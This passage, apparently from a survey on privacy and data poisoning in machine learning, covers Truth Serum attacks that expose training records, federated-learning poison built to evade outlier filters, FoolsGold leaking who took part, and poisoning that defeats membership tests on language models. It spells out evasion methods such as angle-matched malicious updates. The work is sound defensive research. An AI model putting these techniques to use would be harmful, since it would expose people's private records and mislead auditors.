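With 100 features, an attacker can hide about 190 messages without the noise and 470 with it. With 1,000 features, the noise makes the detector almost useless. Gaussian noise would lower the detection threshold to about 5 percentage points, in exchange for a small δ. A larger baseline also helps, because privacy noise shrinks in proportion to the number of messages, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to its square root. If the profile and the new batch each had a million messages, the noise for 100 features would barely affect the detector.

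A provider that keeps its baseline private doesn't need this noise to prevent the leak that Homer and colleagues found. The leak becomes a risk when several organisations share the baseline, or when a developer publishes it as evidence that the training data were clean.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

Poison detection can still protect privacy indirectly. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can poison training data to make other people's records easier to identify. The attack adds mislabelled copies of a target image, so the model learns the wrong label for it. If the correctly labelled original is also in the training set, it conflicts with the copies and has an unusually strong effect on the model.

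Adding eight copies of each target image in CIFAR-10 raised the share of members identified from 7% to 59%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack had the largest effect on images that had been safest. Among the 5% that were originally hardest to identify, four copies raised the share identified from 0.1% to 43%. Images that were already outliers became only slightly easier to identify. A patient therefore can't assume that an ordinary record is safe because it resembles others.

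An attacker who supplies half of the training data can expose everyone else's records at once, although the effect is smaller. The researchers raised the rate for the other party's images from 9% to 16% by giving all of their own images the same label. This could happen if two hospitals trained a model together and one was malicious. Cryptography that lets them combine their data without showing it to each other wouldn't prevent the attack, because the malicious hospital would still follow the agreed procedure, but with bad data.

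Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to make the poison inconspicuous, so a check for identical images with different labels could find the copies. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, deduplication defeated this attack when it used several identical copies, but their own attack, designed to exploit deduplication, worked almost perfectly. Removing poison also doesn't protect the 7% of members that an attacker could identify without it. Differential privacy limits leakage with or without poisoning.

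In federated learning, this kind of poison is harder to detect because the central server sees only the participants' model updates. Many servers discard outlying updates or reduce their influence. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, designed an attack that evades this defence. The attacker computes an update from mislabelled target records and mixes it with an update from correctly labelled ones. The attacker then adjusts the mixture so that its angle to every honest update is no larger than the greatest angle between two honest updates. If honest updates differ by up to 70 degrees, for example, a malicious update within 65 degrees of each of them doesn't stand out, and the server may discard an honest update instead.

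If another participant trains on a target record with its correct label, this counteracts the false label, and the attacker can see that the shared model still classifies the record correctly. The attack got past all the existing filters Mo and colleagues tested. They propose a new filter based on the angles between updates, but say it reduces the attack's success only to a degree.

A filter against poisoning can also reveal who took part in training. FoolsGold, one such filter, reduces the influence of participants who send similar updates, because they may be working together. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an attacker who joined the training with photographs of the same person as the target participant's. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold reduced the influence of both, and the model didn't learn the attacker's photographs. The attacker checked for this and was right 85% of the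 time about whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who didn't exploit the filter. The test involved only five honest participants, and the effect might be weaker in a large network.

### Poisoning that misleads membership tests

Poison can also make membership tests give the wrong answer. This matters to developers who use these tests to check whether cleaning their data worked, and to outsiders who use them to find out what a company trained on. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) studied tests on language models and counted a text as a member if the training data contained the text itself or something sufficiently similar, such as a paraphrase.

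Any such definition needs a boundary, and an attacker can exploit texts on either side of it. The attacker can cause a false positive by planting a text that falls just short of a match but affects the test as a match would. An author could use this to support a false copyright claim against an honest developer. The attacker can also hide a real member by replacing a matching text with one that still counts as a match but has little effect on the test. Replacing one text was enough to hide a member.

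In fine-tuning experiments, the attack made existing membership inference tests perform well below random guessing. Mangaokar and colleagues also proved a trade-off between a test's accuracy on clean data and its resistance to poisoning. A test that responds strongly to one text in the training data is also easier for an attacker to manipulate.

Differential privacy would limit this manipulation too. Replacing one record counts as a removal and an addition, so at ε = 1 and negligible δ, a replacement can raise the chance of a false positive by a factor of at most 7.4. But the same guarantee also prevents an honest test from identifying many members at a low false positive rate. An author or auditor would therefore need other evidence, such as a signed record of where the training data came from.
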